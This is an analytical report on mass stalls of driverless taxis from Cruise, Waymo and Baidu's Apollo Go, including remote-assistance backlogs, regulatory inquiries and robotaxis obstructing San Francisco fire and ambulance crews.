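Wired's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) used internal documents and messages to report two large failures. In one, on the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars sat in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers, or access a tool for steering stopped cars to the side of the road.

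On the night of 28 June, nearly 60 cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server. As many as 20 jammed together downtown, some in crosswalks. Near Golden Gate Park, a driver named Calvin Hu pulled up behind two stopped Cruise cars, with a third in the next lane. More stopped behind him before he could back out, trapping him, another driver and a paratransit bus, which carries disabled passengers. He escaped by driving over the median's curbs. When he walked back a few minutes later, the cars hadn't moved, and he estimated the blockage lasted at least 15 minutes.

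Retrieving the cars was also slow. The Drive's *A Swarm of Self-Driving Cruise Taxis Blocked San Francisco Traffic for Hours* reports, based on a Reddit post, that the first Cruise employee reached the downtown jam after about 20 minutes and set out warning triangles. In all, six or seven employees came, and they eventually moved the cars manually. A Reddit post is weak evidence, but if there were 20 cars, each employee would have had to move about three, which would help explain why the jam lasted so long.

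Cruise told Wired that the cars stuck on 18 May "were able to move over" using their fallback systems, and that its cars pull over and switch on their hazard lights when they have a technical problem. Some of the cars may well have pulled over in May, when staff could not see where any of them were. But Cruise's general description doesn't fit the photographs and eyewitness accounts from June, which place cars in crosswalks and travel lanes. Cruise did not respond to Wired's questions about several other incidents in which its cars had stopped in traffic.

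Cruise did not explain why its cars, which carry their own driving software, stopped when they lost contact with a server. One possible reason is legal. California requires a company to certify that it has a two-way link with each driverless car and its passengers, and Smith told Wired that losing this link might violate Cruise's permits. Losing the link was arguably a reason to end the trip and pull over, but it doesn't explain why many of the cars stopped in the road.

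In a letter in May, an anonymous Cruise employee warned the CPUC, a state regulator, that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and could sometimes recover them only by tow truck. The CPUC gave Cruise its permit to charge for rides just over two weeks after the first outage, and would not tell Wired whether it had considered the letter. Wired found that the outages had apparently caused inconvenience but no injuries.

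### Cruise's two explanations for North Beach

On Friday 11 August 2023, the day after the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides around the clock, about ten Cruise cars stopped on two narrow streets in the North Beach neighborhood. They started moving again after about 15 minutes.

Cruise at first blamed the mobile network. It said that Outside Lands, a large music festival then under way in Golden Gate Park, had caused "wireless bandwidth constraints" and delayed the connection to its cars, according to Oreskovic (2023), in *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco*. *Driverless Cruise Cars Immobilized in San Francisco Traffic Jam*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, still attributes the jam to wireless trouble made worse by a nearby festival.

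A few days later Cruise gave a different account, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). The company said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one of its cars, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in the car's way and prolonged the stop, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it. Cruise still conceded that limited bandwidth had slowed the advisers' guidance to several cars.

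If the second account is right, the connection prolonged the jam but did not start it. More network capacity would have brought the adviser's answer sooner, but it would not have kept one pedestrian from stopping the car or other cars from driving up behind it. Those problems need separate fixes, such as software that copes better with people who tease the car and a dispatch system that keeps other robotaxis off a blocked street.

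There is reason to be wary of both accounts, because both come from Cruise and the second shifts much of the blame to the public. The first is also a little odd physically, because the festival was several miles from North Beach and a crowd mostly uses up the capacity of nearby cell towers. The festival could more easily have delayed help in North Beach by keeping the remote advisers busy. KTVU reports that Cruise provided extra remote help because of the festival congestion, although the company didn't connect this with North Beach.

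Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, thought the distinction made little difference. He told KTVU that, whatever had caused the cars to get stuck, Cruise admitted its remote staff could not communicate with them quickly enough to move them. The cause also made little difference to the drivers behind the cars.

Cruise cars near the festival also stalled that weekend. Oreskovic cites a local report that a police officer took control of one and drove it out of the way, but could not do the same with the others. The street eventually had to close.

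### Waymo in the blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about a stuck car at 5:46 p.m. and kept sending him locations for the next three hours.

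Waymo attributes the delay to overloaded human assistants, not to the network. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed and some answers came late. Waymo also argues that the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals were the main causes of gridlock across the city. That seems fair, since human drivers faced the same signals, but it doesn't explain why the robotaxis needed so much help with them.

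It is unclear how many separate cars stalled in the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This figure counts stoppages, so a car that waited at five dark junctions would count five times. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee refers to "thousands". Thousands in San Francisco alone is hardly credible, because Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across six cities two months later.

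The stoppages still seem numerous compared with the 7,000 successful crossings. If most of the stoppages happened at dark signals, the cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five signals they got through. In at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve the car manually, and first responders moved at least two of those cars.

Before Waymo published its account, Smith had speculated about other causes. The power cut might have taken down the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to receive advice. The assistants might have sent only advice that the software rejected. Waymo might also have sorted and assigned the requests badly, which could create longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Such cars have to be freed in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each one separately.

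A complete loss of communications now looks unlikely, since Waymo was able to direct its fleet to pull over and park. Too few assistants, poor handling of the queue, or cars that trapped one another and kept sending requests for help could still have caused a backlog. Waymo's account doesn't include response times, which would help distinguish between these causes.

The city also had trouble getting through to Waymo. One of its 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). California legislators have since proposed a legal limit on such delays. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a specialist team in the United States responds to collisions, talks to police and arranges towing, but it did not specify whether the same people answer the hotline. If they do, arranging tows that night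 left fewer of them free to answer calls.

### How a backlog grows

A modest rise in requests can cause a very large jam. In a hypothetical example, 800 robotaxis share 40 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute, so the staff can handle 40 requests a minute. Each car stands still from when it sends a request until it receives a response.

If each moving car asks for help once every 30 minutes on an ordinary day, the assistants receive about 26 requests a minute, well within their capacity. At any moment about 26 cars are stopped, each for about a minute.

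Then the traffic signals go dark, and each moving car requests remote help every 10 minutes. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. The queue therefore grows until 400 cars are standing and the 400 still moving send only 40 requests a minute. Since 40 cars leave the queue each minute, each car stands for about 10 minutes. More than 250 cars are already standing after the first 10 minutes.

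Requests per moving car have tripled, but the number of stopped cars has risen about fifteenfold. Staff can keep up with requests until they exceed about one per car every 19 minutes. A queue then forms and remains until something else changes.

| Invented case | Cars standing | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 40 assistants, a request every 30 minutes | about 26 | about 1 |
| 800 cars, 40 assistants, a request every 10 minutes | about 400 | about 10 |
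| 800 cars, 80 assistants, a request every 10 minutes | about 75 | about 1 |
| 400 cars, 40 assistants, a request every 10 minutes | about 40 | about 1 |

The example overstates the problem in one way, because Waymo's cars settle most of their questions without waiting for an answer. But it also leaves out the effect of stopped cars on the rest of the fleet. On a real street they block other robotaxis, which then need help themselves, so a queue of requests could generate more requests.

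Waymo's margin depends on figures it doesn't publish. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 20 in the example. If each request took an assistant 20 seconds, a queue would form if each car asked for help more often than about once every 14 minutes. At a minute per request, the limit would be about once every 42 minutes. Both estimates assume that the whole fleet is on the road and that any assistant can take any request, neither of which is quite true.

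Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests by giving its software information about regional power cuts, so that the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In the example, this fix moves the fleet from the second row of the table back toward the first without hiring anyone, so it is probably the right place to start.

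Fewer human checks mean less waiting, but also fewer chances to catch a mistake before the car enters a junction full of pedestrians and improvising drivers. Judging that tradeoff requires knowing how often a remote assistant's answer changed what the car did at a dark signal, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

Waymo also made vaguer promises to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 of them had already taken. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the city's supervisors doubted that Waymo's promised changes were enough, according to KQED.

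Taking cars off the road also works, as the last row of the table indicates. In December, Waymo paused its service, told cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves, but the cars were already in the jam by then. It acted earlier when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) records that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. Two cars became stuck in San Francisco. The comparison with December is loose, because a flood and a blackout cause different problems and a forecast gives more warning than a substation fire.

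A fix for dark signals will not help much if the next shared problem is different. An earthquake, for example, could knock out the signals, the mobile network and some of the roads at once. Smith and his fellow law professor Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. Smith wants local officials as well as the companies involved in that planning.

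### What Markey's inquiry found about remote staff

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The most useful finding in his office's critical report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), is that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars get help from remote staff. Without that number, nobody outside a company can work out how close it is to a backlog of help requests.

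Waymo replied that the number of requests isn't material, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility argued that companies measure requests differently, so the figures could mislead. Both points are reasons not to judge a car's autonomy by its requests, but they don't settle whether remote assistance has enough capacity. In December, enough of Waymo's requests did need an answer to hold up traffic. Motional came closest to giving a figure. It said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but it has not disclosed the total number of interactions.

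Waymo also treats its ratio of staff to cars as confidential, although the same letter contains both numbers needed for a rough estimate. A California bill, SB 1246, would require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 such staff. That looks excessive, since in the invented example the bill would require 267 assistants, while 80 were enough to prevent a serious queue even in the blackout. A fixed ratio also doesn't account for how often cars request help, which is what changed in December.

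Zoox described a more flexible approach. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they are overloaded, can bring in more people, transfer work to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. These steps deal directly with the cause of a backlog, but only if Zoox notices the overload in time, and in the example the queue grows by dozens of cars a minute at first.

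Much of Markey's report concerns latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Companies reported average one-way latencies of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Markey's office warns that an assistant could give outdated advice in a dangerous situation. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where the software stays in control.

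Latency has very little to do with stalls. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Moving every remote assistant to the United States would therefore save a tenth of a second each way, whereas the stoppages in the December data lasted at least two minutes.

The report's objection to foreign staff is stronger on road rules. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driver's license. Waymo answered that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex cases to its American team.

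All the companies assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, but his office cites a case in which a Waymo car followed it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. It is unclear whether that assistant held an American license. Backlogs could lead to more such errors, because a company under pressure to shorten its queue could push staff to answer faster. Waymo already measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time.

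Several companies told Markey that a car which loses its connection will pull over or otherwise reach a minimal risk condition. Markey's office reads this as an admission that the cars depend on human help. Motional says it stops the car out of caution and to keep track of its fleet. Whether the cars actually pull over matters more to other road users, and Cruise's record in 2022 gives some reason to doubt that they do.

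Waymo wrote in its letter that it alerts remote staff to a collision so that they can confirm it, but that its software is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Koopman criticized a similar arrangement at Cruise, where the car moved off before anyone had looked. The letter does not describe a check for people underneath the car, though Waymo may well have one.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. In his letter, he accepted that such staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup (Markey, 2026). He also announced in a press release that he was preparing legislation, including rules on latency, location and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

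### Baidu's stalled fleet in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, the day Markey published his report, a fleet of robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped. Some were on overpasses and elevated roads, with passengers trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

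*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account that one passenger, Lu Guanggu, gave to a Chinese news outlet. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer his calls. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours.

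Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. These stalls were more dangerous than those in San Francisco, where traffic was slower and drivers like Hu could get out and walk around.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost their link to Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in the driving software. Baidu had not explained the failure when Wang's article appeared, so Zhu's account remains an informed guess. If he is right, the Wuhan failure resembles Cruise's June 2022 outage more than Waymo's backlog, and extra remote assistants would not have helped.

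Zhu also thought that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car did eventually leave the main carriageway, but only after its SOS system had responded, so at that point it could still drive and had somewhere to go. If the car's sensors were working when it first stopped, a fallback that used them to get there might have spared Lu most of the wait.

The Chinese government responded by suspending new licenses for Level 4 vehicles nationwide. It also told local authorities to tighten their safety reviews and stopped companies from expanding or starting new test projects, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. After Cruise's outage in June 2022, California's DMV said it would meet with the company to gather more information.

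## Behaving near fire engines, ambulances and emergency scenes

A robotaxi that waits ten minutes for remote help is mostly a nuisance in ordinary traffic, but at an emergency scene it can keep a ladder away from a burning building. A fire can double in size in one minute, according to *CPUC Status Conference* (2023), a presentation by San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials, including Jeanine Nicholson, then the fire chief, and Darius Luttropp, her deputy for operations.

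### Why stopping for a siren is not enough

California's vehicle code requires drivers to yield to an emergency vehicle approaching with lights and siren. Drivers learn to pull to the right and stop until it has passed. The rule works because the emergency vehicle is moving and needs the lane for only a few seconds.

A fire engine parked at a fire keeps its lights flashing, so a car that stops for flashing lights may stay for as long as the crew is working. On 6 August 2023, a Cruise car stopped behind an engine on Waller Street. The officer who reported the incident thought it had stopped because of the engine's warning lights. The car then rolled backward and forward on the same spot, and the ladder truck that arrived next could not get into position.

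In five incidents that year, crews switched off their warning lights to get a robotaxi moving. This worked at least twice, including at a crash on Cesar Chavez Street, where a police officer also moved the squad car shielding the scene. The Cruise car could then turn away, but the people treating the injured had lost some of their protection from traffic.

A stopped car also takes up space that crews need. Ladder trucks carry ground ladders that come out at the back. On 14 August 2023, a Cruise car stopped about 10 feet behind one ladder truck, and the next day another stopped about 6 feet behind a second truck. Both cars were too close for the crews to have removed their ladders. Neither call turned out to be a serious fire, and the second was an overheated dryer.

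Driving on can be as bad as stopping if there is a fire hose in the road. In a motion to the CPUC, San Francisco (2023) explained that an empty hose can catch in a car's wheel and axle and sweep firefighters off their feet, and that a full one can burst and cut off the water.

A robotaxi near a fire has to work out which space the crew needs and stay out of it, since neither stopping nor moving works as a default. The vehicle code covers part of this by banning drivers from stopping within 15 feet of a fire station driveway and from driving over a fire hose.

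### What firefighters reported in 2022 and 2023

The best evidence is a file of *Unusual Occurrence* reports that San Francisco Fire Department officers wrote between April 2022 and 21 August 2023, which Forbes obtained through a public records request. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* counted at least 68 incidents in the file. Some incidents appear twice, but merging the duplicates still leaves 68, three from 2022 and 65 from 2023. Of these, 46 involved Cruise cars and 21 involved Waymo cars, and one report names no company.

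Earlier counts are lower because they cover a shorter period. Just before the CPUC's vote on 10 August 2023, Mission Local (2023) put the number of reports at about 55 and noted that officers had written the vast majority since May. More robotaxis were on the streets by then, but the department had also started asking for reports. On 26 April, a senior officer wrote on one report that he was instructing battalion chiefs to make sure their crews filed them. Fifty of the 68 incidents happened after that date, so the reports don't reliably show how fast the problem grew.

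The set of 68 reports is probably incomplete as well. The AI Incident Database links *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023), a filing by the city's transport agency, SFMTA, to an incident in which firefighters smashed a Cruise car's front window to keep it from running over their hoses. None of the 68 reports describes this incident.

The reports are also one-sided. Senior officers added comments such as "these things should not be allowed". Nobody at the scene could see what the software was doing, so the reports are weak evidence of why a car stopped. But most came from eyewitnesses who wrote within a few days, gave times and often license plates, and sometimes attached photographs, so they are good evidence of where a car stood and roughly for how long.

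By a rough count, about three-quarters of the incidents happened at least partly because a robotaxi stood still where crews were working or needed to pass. Four times, a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station while the crew was trying to leave on a call. On 7 June 2023, a Waymo car blocked Engine 2 for more than eight minutes, which kept it from responding to a medical call. Another Waymo car had blocked the same station two days earlier.

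The most serious obstruction at a fire happened at 3:50 a.m. on 14 July 2023, when flames were coming out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied apartment building on Post Street. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places from which Truck 5 could have raised its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, gave up on the ladder, and parked on the far side of the street. The Cruise car drove off once the truck was out of its way. The report mentions no resulting injuries.

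On 21 March 2023, two Cruise cars drove into a block of Clay Street that firefighters had closed with caution tape and sandwich boards after a storm brought down trees and trolley wires. The cars went through the tape, caught a low-hanging wire on their roofs, and continued through a second line of tape at the other end of the block. The wire tightened as they drove uphill, until they stopped in an intersection. Two Cruise employees had to back them down half a block to release the wire. The city's transit agency had already cut the power, so nobody was electrocuted.

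The officer who reported this complained that the software had not recognized hitting a heavy wire or dragging it for half a block. The department had already described this kind of failure six months before the October dragging, although the two incidents probably involved different sensors.

The department took its complaints to the CPUC several times. In May 2022, it joined other city agencies in commenting on Cruise's first application to charge for driverless rides (San Francisco, 2022). Nicholson and Luttropp presented their evidence at a CPUC conference on 7 August 2023, three days before the vote. Luttropp also provided a declaration for the city's 16 August motion to suspend Cruise's new permission while the commission considered a rehearing. The city attached the department's reports to the motion, and SFist's *SF City Attorney Files Motion to Halt Roll Out of More Self-Driving*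 (2023) counted 58 incidents in them.

### Where each step went wrong

Near an emergency, a car may have to detect the scene, keep out of it, yield to vehicles on their way there, follow hand signals, back out if it has already driven in, and obey a direct instruction. The reports include failures at each of these tasks.

To detect an emergency scene, a robotaxi must recognize more than the fire engine. During a hose drill on 14 April 2023, a Cruise car stopped at a row of traffic cones, then drove through a jet of water into the work area. It had apparently detected the cones but did not treat them as a closure. On Missouri Street, where a crew had been clearing a fallen tree, two Waymo cars drove up fast and stopped within a few feet of an engine and an officer. Clearer markings might have helped, but a senior officer objected that crews cannot put out cones or flares at every fire to guide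 the cars.

After two Cruise cars met head-on in the only open lane beside his crew, one officer pointed out that most human drivers who see a fire engine in the road go around the block. Robotaxis often kept driving toward the emergency lights. On 5 August 2023, a Waymo car turned into a road near the Legion of Honor museum and stopped between a burning car and the fire engine. Firefighters had to walk around it with a charged hose until colleagues got in and drove it away.

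When a fire engine is still on its way, robotaxis usually fail by stopping in the wrong place. In April 2022, Engine 12 was heading to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck that had stopped in its lane. The engine could have passed in the opposite lane, but a Cruise car coming the other way stopped directly alongside the truck and blocked the road. The engine could not move until the garbage truck's driver came running. A human driver in the Cruise car could have seen the problem and driven another 30 feet.

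Some of the most dangerous moments came when officers were directing traffic by hand. On Pine Street, an officer waved his arms to send a Cruise car around an engine, but the car moved up to within about 6 feet of the engine's back step, close to one of its hoses. On 12 June 2023, Engine 18 was reversing along Lincoln Way while its officer held back traffic. Human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car drove straight at the officer. One of the two firefighters guiding the engine turned to look, and without that firefighter's guidance the engine backed into a parked car.

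Robotaxis that drove into emergency scenes by mistake were often slow to get back out. On 20 April 2023, a Cruise car crept into a fire scene on Sacramento Street until the crew wedged a block under its front tire. A remote operator took 8 to 10 minutes to back it out while a fire officer held up traffic behind it. On 9th Avenue that July, a Cruise car tried to turn around by itself in front of a ladder truck and an ambulance. Crews moved their equipment and a patient away from it while it inched back and forth for about 10 minutes.

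Waymo's remote staff told one crew that they could not move a car backward. They told another crew, on Noe Street, that a person would have to come and move the car there, but it then reversed to the end of the block and turned around on its own. The software could evidently make this maneuver, but the remote worker either did not know this or could not order it.

Instructions from people in the street often did not get through to the car. When a Waymo car blocked Truck 11 on narrow Roanoke Street, the officer asked the remote operator to direct the car into the driveway beside it. The operator replied "yes, I understand", but the car did not move, and the truck had to back out and take another road. Cruise preferred emergency crews to phone a toll-free number, but Luttropp told Understanding AI that his department does not issue phones to its crews. Nicholson and colleagues told the CPUC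 that both companies had blamed errors by remote advisers for some of the incidents they reviewed together.

### Fallbacks, waits and driving errors

Few of these cases clearly involve a minimal-risk maneuver. Many of the cars drove away on their own once the road was clear, which ISO's standard does not allow after such a maneuver. The reports do not show what the software was doing, so the classification below is based on how each car behaved.

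| Incident in 2023 | What the car did | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Clay Street, 21 March | Drove through tape and caught a wire | Driving into a scene |
| Hose drill, 14 April | Drove past cones and through water, then pulled right with hazard lights on | Driving into a scene, then a fallback |
| Sacramento Street, 20 April | Crept toward a fire until firefighters blocked its wheel | Driving into a scene, then a wait for remote help |
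| Roanoke Street, 25 April | Stopped facing a ladder truck and stayed there | Wait for remote help |
| Vermont Street, 31 May | Displayed a collision message, then moved and parked beside an engine | Fallback |
| Post Street, 14 July | Stopped with hazard lights on and left once the truck had moved | Unclear, probably a wait |
| Silver Avenue, 21 August | Ran over a hose, turned a corner and blocked the street for about 45 minutes | Driving into a scene, then a fallback |

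The Vermont Street case is the most relevant to the 2 October dragging. A Cruise car was creeping toward the back of an engine, so a firefighter moved a unit on the car's side, where a mirror would normally be, as the department had taught crews to do. The car stopped briefly, and its screens showed that it had "reported a collision". It then drove to within 18 inches of the engine's bumper, turned into the oncoming lane, and stayed there for a few minutes. If this was the collision response described in Cruise's recall, then four months before the dragging, a Cruise car had registered contact with a person and moved off among firefighters.

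The fallback also made things worse on Silver Avenue, though less dangerously. The car had crossed a fire engine's hose and stopped just short of the engine. It then drove around the corner, which cleared the scene, but stopped again and blocked a different street until a Cruise technician arrived.

Fixing only the fallback would have prevented fewer than half of these incidents. Many began when a car failed to detect that a road was closed. In others, the car may have stopped for a siren, as the law seems to require, without its software detecting that the car was now blocking the way.

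### The ambulance on Harrison Street

The first reports of the best-known case overstated what had happened. Late on 14 August 2023, a city bus hit a man named Sammy Davis near Seventh and Harrison streets. An engine crew and police were already treating him when the ambulance arrived.

The ambulance crew wrote in two reports that the engine and a police car stood in the left-hand lanes of the four-lane, one-way street, and two stationary Cruise cars blocked the two right-hand lanes. Police tried and failed to take manual control of the Cruise cars. Once Davis was in the ambulance, the crew had to find a police officer to move his own car before they could leave. Davis died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital. In the first report, the crew concluded that the delay, "no matter how minimal", had contributed to a poor outcome.

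Cruise denied obstructing the ambulance. It said its cars had yielded and that the ambulance left only 90 seconds after Davis was on a stretcher, according to Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man’s Death*. Cruise also argued that the ambulance could have driven past on the right.

Cruise then showed its video to Understanding AI. The two cars were in the same lane, one behind the other, and other traffic squeezed past in the right-hand lane the whole time. This contradicts the ambulance crew's account of two blocked lanes. The front car left before the crew had loaded Davis, but the rear one stayed for about another minute afterward, for a total of more than six minutes. In the end the fire engine backed up so the ambulance could pass on the left.

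The video does not show clearly whether the right-hand lane was wide enough for an ambulance, and Understanding AI was not sure. It also cannot show whether a minute made a difference to Davis, but two emergency physicians who had not treated him said that was unlikely for someone so badly hurt.

In September, the fire department and the transport agency said that the fire chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs" and called press reports to the contrary inaccurate, according to SFist's *Pedestrian Who Died in August Incident the SFFD Blamed on Cruise Vehicles* (2023). Their statement does not rule out that Cruise vehicles caused a delay.

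The evidence supports the complaint that a robotaxi stood uselessly in an emergency scene for six minutes, but not the claim that Cruise contributed to Davis's death. Cruise's point about the open lane doesn't help its case much, because if other cars had room to leave on the right, the Cruise car probably did too.

Short clips can also mislead. In June 2023, a 13-second video appeared to show a robotaxi obstructing police after a shooting that wounded nine people. Police later said the robotaxi had not delayed anyone, according to NBC New York.

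### The collision with a fire truck

Shortly after 10 p.m. on 17 August 2023, three days after Davis's death, a fire truck hit a Cruise car at an intersection in the Tenderloin neighborhood. The car's only passenger went to the hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe, according to Fortune (2023).

Cruise stressed that its car had entered on a green light, but police told FOX Business' *Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco* that the truck had its lights and siren on. The green light is a weak defense, because a car must yield to a siren whatever the signal shows. A firefighter at the scene told a local station that the car had not yielded properly. It is harder to judge how much time the car had to respond. Cruise said the car identified the truck "almost immediately" after it came into view, but that doesn't establish how long before the crash this happened.

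This was an ordinary driving failure, nearly the opposite of the one on Harrison Street. If Cruise had reduced stalls by making its cars drive less cautiously around flashing lights, it might have caused more collisions like this one. A stall can also lead to a crash indirectly. The day before, a rescue squad heading to the Bay Bridge had collided with an SUV while trying to pass a stalled Waymo car.

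On 18 August, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while the agency investigated (The San Francisco Standard, *Bay Area lawmakers want Cruise and Waymo turn over safety data*, 2023). Cruise agreed (Hetzner, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*, 2023). The company had said in July that its fleet had 390 cars. The cut would roughly halve the number of encounters with fire crews, but it wouldn't improve how each car handled them. Early on 21 August, one Cruise car blocked Truck 12 in its station, and another ran over the hose on Silver Avenue.

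### NHTSA's warning of July 2026

Cruise has since closed, but its rival Waymo has had the same trouble on a larger scale. Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2026, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*, AI Directory's summary of news coverage, reports that San Francisco's fire chief complained that the cars now frequently blocked station exits. It also reports that police in Austin said the cars often ignored officers' hand signals, and that one had held up an ambulance for about two minutes. These complaints are secondhand, but they closely match what firefighters wrote in 2023.

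On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews over the past several months. Cars had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He told developers to immediately put their resources into fixing the problem and to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month.

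In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's design or capabilities rather than a broken part. By using the term, Morrison treats the problem as one of design. That fits the 2023 reports, in which cars with no apparent fault stopped in front of fire stations. This framing also makes it harder for a company to dismiss each case as an isolated glitch.

The letter gives no count and names no company or incident, so outsiders cannot check the pattern. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo, which by then ran driverless cars in 11 American cities, as the clear target. Shepardson's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* cites a Waymo car that partly blocked fire trucks on their way to an apartment fire in Dallas in late May. It also mentions videos that reportedly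 show Waymo cars blocking an ambulance and driving through a police scene.

Mariano Elias of the San Francisco fire department told ABC7 San Francisco that the department had 31 internal reports, but did not say what period they covered, so they can't show whether matters have improved since 2023 (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Waymo's growth also complicates any comparison, because a larger fleet will meet more fire engines even if each car behaves better. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had seen improvements over the last couple of years.

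However, Elias still describes the typical case in almost the same way. A fire engine and a Waymo car meet nose to nose, and the car detects the siren and stops. A stopped robotaxi was also in Engine 12's way in April 2022.

Waymo declined to comment to Axios on the letter. It had earlier responded to the complaints by praising its partnership with emergency crews and calling their feedback instrumental to its improvements. It also said it had trained more than 35,000 emergency responders, up from the 25,000 it reported after the December blackout. Training can help firefighters move a stopped car sooner, but it doesn't help the car recognize a closed road. Waymo described a more direct remedy in 2023, when it told Understanding AI that it had a system in Phoenix for notifying it of emergencies and was working on one for San Francisco. Waymo could use such notifications to route cars around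 a known fire, though probably not in the first minutes, before anyone has sent an alert.

*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's review of that summer's policy changes, notes that the letter is not a binding rule and sets no performance standard. According to Axios, NHTSA had not opened a defect investigation by mid-July. On 30 July the agency announced a public docket for new federal guidance on emergency crews, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash.

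Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, wants binding requirements. His AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would provide for an emergency hotline and orders to keep cars out of an area, and would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless cars must behave around emergency crews. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief support the bill. To become law in its present form, it would have to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

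## Getting a stopped car out of the way

Whatever made a robotaxi stop in the road, someone must first notice that it is stuck and reach a person at the company who can help. Remote staff may be able to get the car moving. If they can't, a police officer or firefighter may drive it away, or the company sends a technician or a tow truck. These later steps generally take longest because people have to travel to the car.

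### From noticing the car to towing it

A company that tracks its fleet can still have trouble noticing a stuck car, because a car causing a traffic jam is standing still just like the cars waiting in it. The car causing the jam has open road ahead, but software that has got stuck may also be wrong about whether the road is open. A firefighter whose way is blocked will therefore often know about the stuck car before the company does.

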